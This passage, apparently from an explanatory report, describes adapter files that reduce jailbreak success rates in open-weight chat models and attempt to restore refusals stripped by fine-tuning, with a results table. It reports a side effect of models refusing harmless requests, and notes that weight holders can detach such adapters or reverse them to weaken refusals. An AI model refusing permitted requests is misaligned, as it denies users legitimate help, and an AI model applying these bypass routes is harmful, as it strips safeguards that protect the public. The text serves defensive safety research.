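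On one set of jailbreaks, the adapter cut the success rate from 40.05 to 7.80 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, from 18.30 to 0.45 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 56.70 to 7.15 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. General knowledge scores fell by about one percentage point for Qwen and Llama and by 3.5 points for Mistral. When Mou and colleagues trained all of Llama's weights on the same examples instead, its knowledge score fell from 54.48 to 9.34 per cent. Models trained this way often refused harmless questions too.

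They also added protection in three rounds, each covering new types of jailbreak. The jailbreak success rate for Llama fell from 18.30 to 10.80, then 5.75, then 1.50 per cent, with little loss of general ability. An operator could respond to newly discovered jailbreaks in the same way, without retraining the whole model.

All the tests in both sets of results started from official chat models that already had refusal training. They show that a small file can strengthen refusals, but not that it can restore refusals someone has removed.

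Han and Takahashi came closer to testing restoration. They extracted each official model's representation of harmful requests, stored it as a rank-one adapter, and attached the adapter to fine-tuned versions of the same model. This takes one or two minutes for a small model and needs no training. One file works for every version with the same base model.

The table gives average scores out of 100. A higher safety score means fewer harmful answers, and a higher acceptance score means fewer refusals of harmless requests.

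| Fine-tuned models | Safety of official model | Safety before adapter | Safety with adapter | Acceptance before adapter | Acceptance with adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight Llama 1B versions | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 | 30.0 | 27.9 |
| Four Qwen 1.7B versions | 64.0 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 26.3 | 24.4 |
| Four Llama 8B versions | 64.6 | 66.0 | 67.2 | 31.3 | 26.9 |
| Four Qwen 27B versions | 55.0 | 52.7 | 58.3 | 41.1 | 33.5 |

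Safety improved in all four groups, but the models also refused more harmless requests. In the two larger groups, acceptance fell by more than safety rose. A more aggressive version of the adapter raised the small Qwen models' safety score to 77.0 but cut their acceptance score to 4.6, which would make them nearly useless for many customers.

The gains are also uncertain. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote, and all three agreed on only 22.4 per cent of them. Scoring the same answers with only one judge could turn a gain in safety into a loss.

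For the larger models, the adapter often had less effect on uncensored versions than on versions whose makers had tried to keep them safe. One of the small Llama models had its refusals deliberately removed, but its safety score was only 1.9 points below the official model's. Because that gap is so small, the result for this model is weak evidence about whether the adapter could repair a thoroughly stripped model.

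### Why restoring files protect only willing users

Han and Takahashi designed their adapter for a company that wants to offer somebody else's fine-tuned model to the public. The company attaches the adapter, and customers can't remove it because they can only send prompts. They explicitly claim no protection against anyone with access to the weights. A person who runs the model privately can leave the adapter off, or detach it as easily as a company can unload a bad one.

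Merging a restoring adapter into a checkpoint before publication would make the adapter harder to remove, but only for people who download that checkpoint. Someone who wants an uncensored model can use a different checkpoint. Even people who do download the merged one can train the refusals away again, probably with about as much effort as it takes to strip an official release.

Publishing a restoring adapter also carries some risk. Han and Takahashi warn that someone could reverse its effect to weaken refusals. They recommend reviewing such adapters for misuse and releasing them in stages. For most current models the added risk is small, because people can already remove refusals cheaply.
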